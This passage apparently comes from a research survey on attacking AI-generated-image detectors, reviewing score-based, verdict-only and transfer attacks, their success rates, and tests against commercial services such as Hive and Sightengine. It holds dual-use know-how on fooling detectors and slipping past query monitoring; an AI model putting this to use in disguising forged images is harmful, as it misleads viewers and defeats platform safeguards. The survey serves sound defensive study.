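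Xie and colleagues compared R²BA with SimBA and Square Attack on three collections of AI images. Each attack had at most 1,000 queries per image, and SimBA and Square Attack could change a pixel value by up to 20 levels. The success rates below are averages over the three or four detectors tested on each collection. The query counts are for FatFormer, the only detector used on all three collections.

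| Attack | Success, CNNSpot images | Success, GenImage | Success, DRCT images | Mean queries on FatFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 37% | 38% | 26% | 886–971 |
| Square Attack | 81% | 79% | 71% | 178–340 |
| R²BA | 91% | 97% | 88% | 119–167 |

The mean query counts for SimBA and Square Attack probably leave out failed attempts. Square Attack failed on 41% of the GenImage pictures, and counting each failure as 1,000 queries would have put its mean well above 340.

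SimBA did much worse than it had on object classifiers, partly because 1,000 queries is close to the median number it needed there. R²BA's weakest results were 62% and 69%, both against versions of UnivFD.

R²BA sends its versions of an image in batches of 100, so its lowest possible query count is 100. On GenImage it always fooled FatFormer, with a mean of 119 queries. At least four images in five must therefore have passed in the first round, when the settings are random and the score has not yet guided anything. A separate test, apparently with one random edit per image, got 24% past FatFormer. At that rate, a hundred different tries will almost always include one that passes, as with the hundred portraits, so verdicts without scores would have been nearly enough to fool this detector.

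Against UnivFD, one random edit succeeded only 0.5% of the time, while R²BA reached 90% with a mean of 262 queries. The score probably helped here, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of better guidance from that of more tries.

Some of R²BA's success doesn't depend on combining edits. When it could choose only the JPEG quality, all of the GenImage pictures still passed FatFormer, and the average success rate over three detectors was 82%. An attacker has very little to search for when compression shifts a detector's score.

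R²BA's changes can be visible, although the paper describes them as invisible. The structural similarity between edited and original images averaged 0.72 to 0.77, lower than for *RAID*'s perturbations at 8/255, and some edited images have a visible patch of light. But a slightly blurred or compressed picture looks like many others online, so a viewer has less reason to suspect it than a picture covered in the coloured blocks that Square Attack leaves.

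A newer comparison in *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found higher success rates. It tested the attacks against four detectors, with 1,000 queries each and a budget of 16/255. SimBA succeeded on 71% of the images on average, Square Attack on 99.9% and R²BA on 99.6%. The detectors probably account for much of the difference. The researchers trained all four themselves on 12,000 images, half of them faces from the one generator used in the test, and the detectors were more than 95% accurate on such images before the attack. FatFormer and UnivFD, against which Square Attack had a success rate of about 60%, are published detectors designed to work across generators.

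Their own attack, TIGA, applies the score-difference method while the image is still being generated. The generator builds a face in 50 steps, working on a compressed version with 12,288 numbers instead of the finished picture's 786,432. At each step TIGA tries ten directions, queries the detector for the score a little way forward and a little way back along each, and steers the image towards "real", which takes 50 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 queries in total. It also uses three substitute detectors to choose promising directions. TIGA succeeded on every image with both the queries and the substitutes, on 94% without the substitutes, and on 83% without the queries. Removing the queries also left far more visible distortion, so the queries contributed more than the substitutes, at least on these detectors.

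What an attacker learns from queries may apply only to the detector queried. Du and colleagues tested the attacked images on detectors that had not been used in the attack. One of them, Effort, classified 22% of the unaltered AI images as real, but only about 1% of the images altered by Square Attack. The changes that fooled the attacked detector made Effort more likely to flag the images as AI-generated.

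The small changes were also easy to destroy. After the lightest blur in the test, the four original detectors classified only 3% to 30% of SimBA's images as real, compared with 76% to 93% of the images from R²BA, whose edits already include blur.

### Finding the boundary from verdicts

An attacker learns much less from a verdict. In the three-value example, the original image and all three nudged copies come back as "AI", so the attacker learns nothing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that small changes flip the verdict only next to the decision boundary. The attacker therefore has to find the boundary first.

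The attacker can find the boundary by bisection, starting from any picture that the detector calls real. Suppose this is a photograph with the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, for which z = −1. Blending it with the AI image in equal parts gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The detector calls this blend "real" but calls a blend with 25% of the photograph "AI", so the boundary lies between 25% and 50%. Each further query halves the remaining interval, and ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the distance between the two pictures. Here it lies at a little over 44%. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the picture, because the search runs along a single line.

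The blend that passes is useless as a forgery because 44% of it is another photograph. Pictures closer to the AI image would also pass, since the blend's overall distance from it is 0.27 and the nearest point on the boundary is 0.21 away. Verdict-only attacks use most of their queries to close this gap by moving along the boundary towards the AI image.

The first of them was Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018. It starts with a picture that the detector already classifies as "real". At each step, it moves the picture slightly sideways in a random direction, then slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if the verdict is still "real". Extra queries only make the final picture closer to the original.

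HopSkipJump, from 2019, uses the verdicts to work out which way the boundary faces. It submits copies of a picture on the boundary, each with a slight random change. It then adds up the changes from copies the detector labeled "real" and subtracts the changes from copies it labeled "AI".

The three-value detector shows why this works. An attacker at the boundary can move the three values up or down in eight combinations. Two leave the score unchanged. Of the other six, the detector labels three "real" and three "AI". Adding the "real" combinations and subtracting the "AI" ones gives −2, +2 and −6, which means lowering the first value, raising the second, and lowering the third by the most. The ideal direction is −2, +1 and −3, so the six verdicts are enough to get every sign right and estimate the sizes fairly well. HopSkipJump then takes a step in the estimated direction, bisects back towards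 the original until it meets the boundary again, and repeats from there.

Random changes to a picture on the boundary between "AI" and "real" land on each side about equally often. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that about half of the queries in existing verdict-only attacks are flagged for this reason. These flags matter on a social network that suspends accounts for uploading forbidden pictures, but they matter less on a public checking page, where an "AI" verdict is an ordinary result.

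Attackers need many more queries when they see only a model's verdicts and not its scores. Guo, Gardner and colleagues list average query counts for attacks on the same object classifier, ResNet-50. Boundary Attack needed 123,407, and two later verdict-only attacks needed 71,100 and 30,000. SimBA, which uses the scores, needed 1,665 and made a smaller change. HopSkipJump was designed to use fewer queries, but *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that with fewer than 1,000 queries, methods that rely on the shape of the boundary get too little feedback at the start. Several newer attacks, including the one in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), therefore also use the gradient of a substitute model as a guide.

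### Verdict-only attacks on AI-image detectors

An attack on an object classifier can often start from random noise, because any wrong label will do and a classifier with 1,000 labels will usually give noise a label other than the original image's. An AI-image detector has only two classes, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *FBA2D* that an attack which worked well on object classifiers had a success rate close to zero on these detectors when it started from noise. They explain that the features of generated images occupy only a small region of all possible images, which random noise rarely hits.

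Taken literally, this explanation applies to forgery, where the attacker wants the detector to flag a real photograph. For removal, noise would be a good starting point if the detector classified it as real, and detectors differ on this. In the *TIGA* tests, adding strong noise made three of the four detectors classify most images as real, whichever attack had produced them. One of the three, built on ResNet-50, classified under 1% of SimBA's images as real after the lightest noise and all of them after the strongest. But Xie and colleagues found that their detectors tended to label heavily distorted pictures as AI.

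The results for ADBA, another verdict-only attack in the *FBA2D* comparison, are consistent with one class being easier to attack than the other. On one collection, its success rate was between 48% and 50% against all nine detectors at the loosest limit. An attack that always works on one class and never on the other would give that result if half the test images were real.

FBA2D avoids the problem by starting from a picture that is sure to be in the other class, as in the bisection example, unless it can get a better starting picture using a substitute detector, GramNet. The attack computes a perturbation on GramNet with a budget of 8/255, averages the images from the last few steps and sends the result to the target. If the target's verdict flips, the search begins from that image.

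From its starting point, FBA2D shrinks the change in steps. At each step, it picks a new picture that forms a triangle with the original and the current picture. If the angle at the new picture is 90° and the angle at the original is 30°, the new change is cos 30°, or 87%, of the old one. The attack sends the new picture to the detector and keeps it if the verdict is still wrong. Sixteen successful steps of this kind would cut the change to a tenth of its starting size.

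The method also limits the patterns it tries, altering only coarse detail in AI images and only the coarsest and finest detail in real photographs. Chen and colleagues chose these ranges by experiment and say they have no theoretical explanation for them.

They tested it on nine detectors with at most 500 queries, and counted an attack as successful if the verdict flipped and the RMSE stayed within a limit. The table averages their results on GenImage, where the AI images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

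| Largest RMSE allowed | In levels | FBA2D, nine detectors | HopSkipJump, nine detectors | FBA2D, five detectors | HopSkipJump, five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 96% | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 89% | 57% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 64% | 15% | 45% | 6% |

The attacks succeed much less often as the permitted change shrinks. An RMSE of 0.1 is a change of 25 levels on average, which is often easy to see. At 0.01, the only limit here that comes close to an invisible change, HopSkipJump succeeded 4% to 26% of the time, depending on the detector, and FBA2D succeeded 31% to 89% of the time.

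The five-detector columns leave out Swin Transformer, PatchCraft, AIDE and Effort because their results follow each other too closely. At an RMSE of 0.1, five comparison attacks each have a success rate exactly 0.7 points lower on AIDE than on Swin Transformer, and exactly 0.4 points lower on Effort. Separate runs on four detectors this different would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the averages for the other five are safer to rely on.

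The substitute detector also affects how to read the table. A perturbation within 8/255 has an RMSE of at most 0.031, so whenever GramNet's perturbation flips the target's verdict, the attack meets the limits of 0.1 and 0.05 with a single query. The success rates in those two rows therefore partly measure how well a perturbation transfers between detectors, and the attack really depends on its queries only at 0.01. HopSkipJump did not use a substitute detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute works poorly when the target's design is very different, as with a vision transformer.

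The limit of 500 queries was evidently not strict either. An appendix gives mean counts between 501 and 728 for FBA2D.

The rates also mix removal with forgery. For three detectors, the researchers report the two separately, with both searches confined to the coarsest 10% of patterns. Against CNNSpot, which Wang's group introduced, removal got 99% of AI images past the detector at an RMSE of 0.05, while forgery got only 36% of real photographs flagged. At 0.01, the figures were 49% and 13%. This agrees with what Carlini and Farid found with full access to Wang's detector. The order reversed for a vision transformer, where at 0.01 forgery succeeded 92% of the time and removal 53%.

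Five hundred near-identical uploads may also attract attention. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a query-monitoring system recognised attacks on ImageNet classifiers after 45 queries on average. Most of the attacks above need more queries than that, although Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries.

An attacker can also use the results of one search for many pictures. *PolyJuice Makes It Real* (2025) uses only the detector's verdicts to look for one way of steering an image generator that works for many images and prompts. Once the attacker has found it, a new picture needs no search of its own. The queries would presumably be different pictures rather than copies of one, so monitoring for near-duplicates would find little.

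## Perturbations prepared on a substitute detector

An attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute detector and upload the altered image to the real target once. Researchers call this a transfer attack because the perturbation has to carry over from one model to another. Query monitoring doesn't help against it, since the service receives one image rather than a series of near-copies.

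### A weaker copy was enough

Carlini and Farid tried this attack on Wang's detector in 2020. As a substitute, they trained a network on at least a million images, half real and half from ProGAN, the generator Wang's group had also used. Their network had 18 layers instead of 50, did not start from a model already trained on ImageNet, and was trained without the random blurring and compression that Wang's group applied. It was a worse detector than Wang's, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.96.

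They then ran their one-level attack on this substitute, which cut its AUROC to 0.003, and gave the same images to Wang's detector. The AUROC of Wang's detector fell from 0.96 to 0.22, so AI images usually scored lower than real ones. Carlini and Farid call this their weakest and most realistic attack.

However, both detectors were residual networks, a standard convolutional design, and both were trained on images from the same generator. Later tests suggest that these similarities helped the attack a great deal.

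### How alike two detectors must be

Carlini and Farid explain transfer by the similarity of the boundaries that different models learn for the same task. The invented linear detector gives an idea of how much similarity an attack needs. Suppose the attacker does not know its weights, but has a substitute and changes each pixel value against the sign of the substitute's weight. Where the target's weight has the same sign, the change lowers the target's z. Where it has the opposite sign, the change raises it. If the signs agree for a share p of the values, and agreement has nothing to do with the size of a weight, z falls by

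(2p − 1) × the fall that the target's own weights would give.

A change of one level based on the target's own weights lowered z by 2.95, and a fall of 1.90 was enough to bring the score from 87% to 50%. A substitute's weights give that fall only if the two detectors agree on at least 82% of the signs. A change of 8 levels multiplies the 2.95 by eight, to 23.6, so agreement on 54% is enough. If the signs agree only 50% of the time, as they would for two unrelated detectors, the changes cancel out at any size.

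Real networks are not linear, so these percentages can't be used to predict the result for a particular pair. But tests on real detectors show that faint perturbations transfer badly, and that a larger budget hardly helps when the substitute is a poor match.

### Four detectors attacked from outside

Mavali and colleagues compared several attacks on the same four detectors. UnivFD trains a single layer on top of CLIP. DRCT trains on images paired with copies reconstructed by a diffusion model, and comes in two versions, one built on CLIP and one on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The fourth detector, called Corvi in the paper, is a convolutional network that skips the usual first downsampling step to keep fine detail. All four were trained on the same part of GenImage, whose AI images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

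The test used 1,500 images, half of them real, with 500 from each of three collections. The Synthbuster images were uncompressed photographs and matching pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chameleon contains AI images that people had mistaken for photographs. The third set combined images from GPT-4o with Synthbuster's photographs. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The simplest attack follows the gradient of one substitute for ten steps. The ensemble attack averages the gradients of the three detectors other than the target, which favours changes that fool all three. The attack with varied inputs also averages these gradients, but it randomly transforms the image before each step, for instance by resizing it, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. The universal attack uses the same three substitutes to compute one pattern that is added to every image.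 For comparison, a score-based attack used no substitute but could query the target up to 500 times.

| Attack | AUROC, main results | AUROC, average of results by collection | AI images caught at 5% FPR, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.875 | 59.7% |
| One substitute | 0.488 | 0.488 | 18.2% |
| Three substitutes | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0% |
| Three substitutes, varied inputs | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.0% |
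| One pattern for all images | 0.076 | 0.368 | 0.2% |
| 500 score queries | 0.738 | 0.649 | 31.9% |

The paper reports these results both as overall averages and by collection, and the two sets of figures differ for the last four attacks. The gap is widest for Corvi, whose AUROC under the ensemble attack is 0.000 in the main results and 0.503 in the breakdown. The breakdown fits better with the other tests, because no single substitute had lowered Corvi's AUROC below 0.609. The paper's text quotes figures from both. The order of the attacks is the same either way, and the detectors are useless against varied inputs even by the milder figures.

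These attacks would help a forger somewhat less than the table suggests, because Mavali and colleagues also perturbed the real photographs to make them look generated. This lowers the AUROC more than disguising the AI images alone would, and it raises the threshold at which 5% of real images are flagged, so more AI images fall below it.

The researchers also tried perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and found that larger budgets noticeably reduced image quality but made most of the attacks only slightly more effective.

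### Why transfer follows families

The average of 0.488 for one substitute covers twelve pairs of detectors with very different results. Perturbations computed on DRCT's CLIP version cut UnivFD's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.180, and perturbations computed on UnivFD cut the CLIP version's from 0.877 to 0.075. Perturbations from the two convolutional detectors lowered UnivFD's AUROC only to 0.805 and 0.775.

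*RAID* found the same division with seven detectors. Three use CLIP, and three, including Wang's, are convolutional networks that process the whole image. The seventh, by Cavia and colleagues, scores patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The researchers first retrained four of the detectors because the published versions did badly on the benchmark's images. Retraining raised the AUROC of Wang's detector from 0.46 to 0.99. They then used each detector in turn as a substitute for the others, on 5,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the target's AUROC for five of the seven detectors. Where substitute and target are the same, the attack is white-box.

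| Perturbation computed on | UnivFD | DRCT (CLIP) | Corvi | Wang | DRCT (ConvNeXt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Corvi | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Wang | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| All six others together | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

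Perturbations prepared on one detector in the CLIP group work almost as well against the others as perturbations prepared on the target itself. The same is true between Corvi's and Wang's detectors. Perturbations transferred between the CLIP group and those two are nearly useless. Doubling the budget to 32/255 helped little, with UnivFD's perturbations lowering the AUROC of Wang's detector to 0.90 instead of 0.93.

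De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP detectors alter coarser patterns than attacks on convolutional detectors. This may explain why perturbations prepared on a convolutional detector transfer poorly to a CLIP detector, because changes to fine detail barely affect what a CLIP detector uses. In the linear example, this corresponds to two detectors that agree on little more than half of the signs.

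The table also shows an asymmetry that the division into families does not explain. Perturbations prepared on Corvi defeat the ConvNeXt version of DRCT, but those prepared on the ConvNeXt version have almost no effect on Corvi. Mavali and colleagues found the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.007 for the first attack and 0.764 for the second. Corvi may rely on a wider range of traces, though neither study tested this. An attack on Corvi would then have to disturb everything the ConvNeXt detector uses, while an attack on the ConvNeXt detector would leave Corvi with other evidence.

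Two detectors can have more in common than their network design. DRCT's two versions share a training method, and in tests by Mavali and colleagues, perturbations from the CLIP version cut the ConvNeXt version's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.164. To separate such influences, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces for *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. They attacked 2,000 manipulated images at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods, and CW-EOT, which optimises the perturbation across small random rotations, shifts, size changes and noise.

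For each feature, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other features fixed. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each feature added to the attack success rate.

| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Manipulated faces used in training | +3.2 | +19.0 |
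| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

The effect of pretraining matters for secret detectors because few companies train a large image model from scratch. If a detector's makers start from a public model such as CLIP, an attacker can download the same model, and fine-tuning evidently does not remove its weaknesses. The 60 detectors were not very good, though, with an average AUROC of 0.753 on a mixture of manipulation methods and 0.626 when the real faces came from another collection.

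Perturbations sometimes fail to transfer even when the substitute has the same design as the target detector. *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to make 1,403 AI images pass four detectors. Competitors could see two of the detectors, while the organisers kept a vision transformer and a frequency-based network hidden until the end. The team trained a vision transformer of the same design as the hidden one, along with a second substitute, and optimised its perturbations on these and the two known detectors. About 98% of the images passed each known detector, but only 45 passed the hidden transformer and 54 passed the frequency detector (3% to 4%).

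Göller and colleagues suspect that few of their images passed the hidden detectors because of a difference in training data. The organisers had trained those detectors on a second collection of real faces that the team had not used. The competition also scored how closely each image resembled its original, so the team kept the perturbations on the 710 low-resolution images extremely faint. Five of these passed the hidden transformer, compared with 40 of the 693 high-resolution images, which carried stronger perturbations made with varied inputs. The entry came third despite these low pass rates.

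### Pools of substitutes

An attacker who does not know the target's family can prepare perturbations on several substitute detectors at once. In *RAID*'s table, using the other six detectors together brought every target's score down to 0.26 or less, except for the patch-based detector, which fell to 0.36. This included targets that a badly chosen single substitute had left unaffected. If the attacker knows the family, one well-matched substitute may work better. Perturbations prepared on Corvi's detector alone cut the score of Wang's to 0.01, compared with 0.26 for all six together.

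This test is easier for the attacker than it looks, because the pool still contained detectors similar to the target. When the researchers left out one CLIP detector, two others remained, and when they left out Corvi's or Wang's convolutional network, the other remained. The released benchmark is a harder test. It starts from 4,800 photographs and 19,200 AI images from four generators, compressed to match the photographs so that detectors cannot use file quality to tell them apart. The researchers attacked every image on all seven detectors at once, with three algorithms and three budgets, which made 216,000 attacked images. They then ran nine other detectors on the main part of the collection.

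The effect varied much more. At 16/255, four detectors with other pretrained networks lost 13% to 28% of their AUROC and ended between 0.65 and 0.75. Three independently trained detectors, AIDE, Effort and DDD, lost 20% to 25%. The remaining two fell much further, OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA from 0.93 to 0.34. The perturbation, prepared on seven public detectors, weakened all nine new detectors but reversed the ranking of real and generated images only for those two.

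Mamede and colleagues measured how often perturbations computed on substitute detectors flipped a target detector's correct verdicts. Perturbations from a single substitute flipped an average of 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, although both attacks succeeded almost every time on the detector they were computed on. When the researchers counted an image as beaten if a perturbation from any other detector in the collection flipped the verdict, the average rose to 96.4%. It was still 64.5% after they excluded every substitute that had the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images.

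These last two figures are upper bounds, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody knows in advance which perturbation will work. To find out, an attacker would have to upload the versions one after another. The 59 substitutes and two attacks give 118 versions of each picture, or 60 to 80 under the stricter rule. All lie within 8 levels of the same original, so to a monitoring system this search would look much like any other run of near-identical queries.

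The choice of substitutes matters as well as their number. Du and colleagues tested images from their TIGA attack, which combines queries with three substitutes, on three detectors not used in the attack. When TIGA queried a transformer called DeiT and its substitutes included EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the images fooled the three detectors 68%, 86% and 49% of the time. When DeiT and EfficientNet swapped roles, the rates were 47%, 67% and 22%. Du and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet's gradients contributed more than DeiT's. They also found that perturbations added to finished pictures depended too closely on the low-level statistics of one target, while TIGA's changes transferred more consistently.

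*Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes FPBA, a method meant to give the benefit of a pool of substitutes with only one model. It turns a trained substitute into a Bayesian network without retraining it. Each parameter then has a range of plausible values instead of one fixed value, and each draw from those ranges gives a slightly different detector. A perturbation that fools many draws depends less on the quirks of any one. FPBA also works in the frequency domain, on coarse and fine patterns instead of separate pixels. The paper reports successful attacks across convolutional networks and transformers, against several defences, on compressed images, and on detectors tested on images from generators they were not trained on. These results suggest that the poor transfer between detector families in *RAID*'s table is a limit of the plain gradient attack, not of transfer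 in general.

An attacker may not know which autoencoder a detector uses to score reconstruction error. Demchenko and colleagues made perturbations that transferred between the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Detectors that used Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder tended to resist the attacks best, even when the attacker had targeted that autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues varied both the training data and the detection method between substitute and target, and report that detectors stayed highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew neither.

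### After resizing and compression

A perturbed image often goes through a social network before anyone checks it. Terms of service rule out large tests on live platforms, so Mavali and colleagues simulated the processing. The ordinary version shrinks the image and compresses it as a JPEG. The heavy version, meant to represent repeated sharing or aggressive compression, blurs the image, halves its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise. The AUROCs below are from the paper's main results.

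| Attack | No processing | Ordinary processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| One substitute | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Three substitutes | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Three substitutes, varied inputs | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| One pattern for all images | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| 500 score queries | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

Ordinary processing destroys much of the single pattern and some of the plain ensemble perturbation, but it has little effect on the attack with varied inputs. That attack resizes the image at random while it computes the perturbation, which eliminates changes that work only at one exact size. The results by collection show the same order but a weaker effect. After ordinary processing, the average is 0.087 for varied inputs and 0.427 for the plain ensemble.

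Heavy processing brings the AUROC for most of the attacked images back to around 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. This does little to help the detector's owner, because heavy processing alone cuts the share of AI images caught at a 5% false positive rate from 59.7% to 34.8%.

*RAID* does not test its perturbations against resizing or JPEG compression, and they were not designed to withstand either. Saving them as PNG files changed no AUROC by more than 0.01, but saving as PNG only rounds pixel values to whole levels.

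### Transfer compared with queries

In tests by Mavali and colleagues, attacks using 500 queries hurt detectors less than any transfer attack did, and they call query attacks less promising under current constraints. Chen and colleagues, however, flipped most verdicts in about as many queries with FBA2D, which uses only the detector's verdicts. Several differences between the two tests explain why the results differ.

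One reason the score-based attack did poorly is that it used 50 queries for each estimate of the gradient, so its 500 queries allowed only ten steps. By the √(k/n) rule, 50 random patterns (k) capture only about 2% of the gradient's length in an image with 150,528 values (n). Mavali and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small number of queries and the sampling method. Square Attack, which uses queries more efficiently, did much better in tests by Xie and colleagues, though with twice as many queries and larger changes to the image.

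FBA2D's best results also came with larger changes than a budget of 8/255 allows. But it still flipped roughly half of the verdicts at an RMSE of 0.01, a tighter limit on overall size, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

At that limit, much of FBA2D's advantage probably comes from its substitute detector, GramNet. GramNet supplies the starting perturbation, so the first step is itself a transfer attack. HopSkipJump, which had no substitute, did far worse.

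The measures also differ, since FBA2D's success rate counts flipped verdicts and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate real images from generated ones. Mavali and colleagues also report accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which allows a rough comparison. The query attack lowered that accuracy from 75.8% to 59.5%, so it flipped at least a fifth of the correct verdicts, which is still far below FBA2D's rate.

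The choice of images explains less. FBA2D's GenImage test and the Synthbuster part of the other study both used AI images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the three collections, the query attack was weakest on Synthbuster, where it left an AUROC of 0.797.

An attacker can combine the two methods, as both TIGA and FBA2D do. An attacker who uses only a transfer attack can't tell whether it worked, but can check with a single upload to a public detector.

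## Tests on commercial detection services

Most of the detectors attacked in the tests so far were research models that the attackers could run on their own computers. Companies keep the models behind their services secret and can replace them at any time. Researchers have tested several of these services, almost always by altering images beforehand and uploading each version once. None of the tests below used a score-based or verdict-only attack, which usually needs hundreds of queries for each image. Guo and colleagues could run 100 checks a day on the free pages of Hive and Illuminarty. At that rate, a 500-query attack on one image would take five days, and attacking 200 images would take almost three years.

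Some tests used calculated perturbations, which require skill and a substitute detector. Others used ordinary edits such as noise, blur and compression, which require neither and happen to many pictures online even when no one is trying to fool a detector.

### Calculated perturbations against Hive

Mavali and colleagues tested the most effective attack from their laboratory tests, the ensemble attack with varied inputs, on Hive. They computed the perturbations using all four of their research detectors together and uploaded the images through Hive's free web page. The page's rate limits limited the sample to 200 images, 100 from Synthbuster and 100 from Chameleon.

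| Measure | Images | Unaltered | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Synthbuster | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.738 |
| AUROC | Chameleon | 0.978 | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.9 | Synthbuster | 100% | 82% | 65% |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.9 | Chameleon | 91% | 77% | 75.7% |
| AI images caught at 5% FPR | Synthbuster | 100% | 72% | 30% |
| AI images caught at 5% FPR | Chameleon | 98% | 52% | 30% |

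On unaltered images, Hive did far better than the four research detectors. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and the average share of AI images it caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 99% to 30%. The same type of attack had reduced the research detectors' AUROC almost to zero. Hive lost a little over a fifth of its AUROC, about as much as most of the independent detectors lost on *RAID*'s perturbed images.

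Results differed between the two collections, which the averages don't show. On Chameleon, at Hive's recommended threshold of 0.9, doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the share of AI images Hive caught from 72% to 82%. It also raised the share of photographs Hive wrongly flagged from 18% to about 31%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that a strong perturbation in high-resolution images adds an artefact resembling the traces of a generator.

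Hive still flagged about four in five of the AI-generated images as AI after the stronger perturbation, so a forger with a picture like those in Chameleon would have gained little from it. The AUROC fell largely because the perturbed photographs scored higher. The result is more useful for discrediting a genuine photograph. Hive's overall accuracy on the unaltered Chameleon images was 91%, so if half of them were photographs, it flagged at most 18% of those before the attack. At 8/255 it flagged nearly a third, at a threshold high enough that false alarms should be rare.

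On Synthbuster, the main effect was probably that Hive missed AI images. Mavali and colleagues do not report separate figures for the dataset's AI images and photographs, but they contrast it with Chameleon, where the main effect was false alarms. If Hive flagged no more than 5% of the perturbed Synthbuster photographs, its 65% accuracy means that it caught only 30% to 35% of the AI images.

Each collection has about 50 photographs, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to only two or three of them, and their scores set the threshold. The fall from 99% to 30% is therefore a rougher measurement than the fall in AUROC.

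Mavali and colleagues do not say when they uploaded the images. Their paper first appeared in 2024 and its current version cites crime figures for 2025, so the test could come from any of the last three years. They reported the results to Hive, whose team confirmed that they were valid. The paper does not mention any later change to Hive's model or a second test.

### Hive and Sightengine on the same images

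*RAID* includes a smaller test of two services, which it describes as preliminary. The researchers sent Hive and Sightengine 50 photographs, 50 AI images, and a perturbed copy of each AI image, made using all seven of the benchmark's detectors. They do not state the perturbation budget or the date of the test.

| Service | AI images flagged, unaltered | AI images flagged, perturbed | Mean score, unaltered | Mean score, perturbed |
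|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 66% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Hive | 60% | 44% | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Neither service flagged any of the photographs. Sightengine caught 33 of the 50 AI images before they were perturbed and none afterward, a drop that cannot be chance. Its mean score on the perturbed images was 0.01, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 would hardly have helped. *RAID* also shows one case in which a single substitute detector was enough. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine rated the picture fake with 70% confidence, but rated it real with 91% confidence after the researchers added a perturbation computed on Corvi's detector alone.

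Hive's drop was eight images, from 30 to 22 out of 50. With a sample that small, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The test is somewhat more sensitive than that margin suggests because it compares the same pictures with and without the perturbation.

More surprisingly, Hive caught only 60% of the unaltered AI images from *RAID*, after catching every AI image in the Synthbuster sample. The small size of *RAID*'s images, which are 256-by-256-pixel crops, and their matched compression may explain the drop, since both leave a detector less evidence.

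### Art, noise and Glaze

An earlier test used art instead of photorealistic pictures. For *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by 53 human artists in seven styles and generated 350 images in the same styles with five AI models. They ran both sets through Hive, Illuminarty and AI or Not, which the paper calls Optic. They counted scores above 60% as "AI" and scores below 40% as "human", and left out the few images in between.

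Hive flagged none of the human works as AI-generated and missed 3% of the AI images. AI or Not missed only 1% of the AI images but flagged 24% of the human works, and Illuminarty flagged 67%. The researchers then altered the AI images in several ways and measured how many each service still flagged.

| Change to the AI images | Hive | AI or Not | Illuminarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 95% |
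| JPEG compression | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Random noise | 89% | 53% | 61% |
| Perturbation calculated on CLIP | 93% | 80% | 94% |
| Glaze, medium | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| Glaze, high | 68% | 58% | 89% |

The calculated perturbation was among the least effective changes, and only the detector AI or Not lost much accuracy. Ha and colleagues had designed it to confuse CLIP, assuming that many detectors build on that model. They had not used a trained detector as a substitute for the commercial ones. Mavali and colleagues prepared their later attack on Hive much more thoroughly, so the 2024 result is less reassuring than it looks beside theirs.

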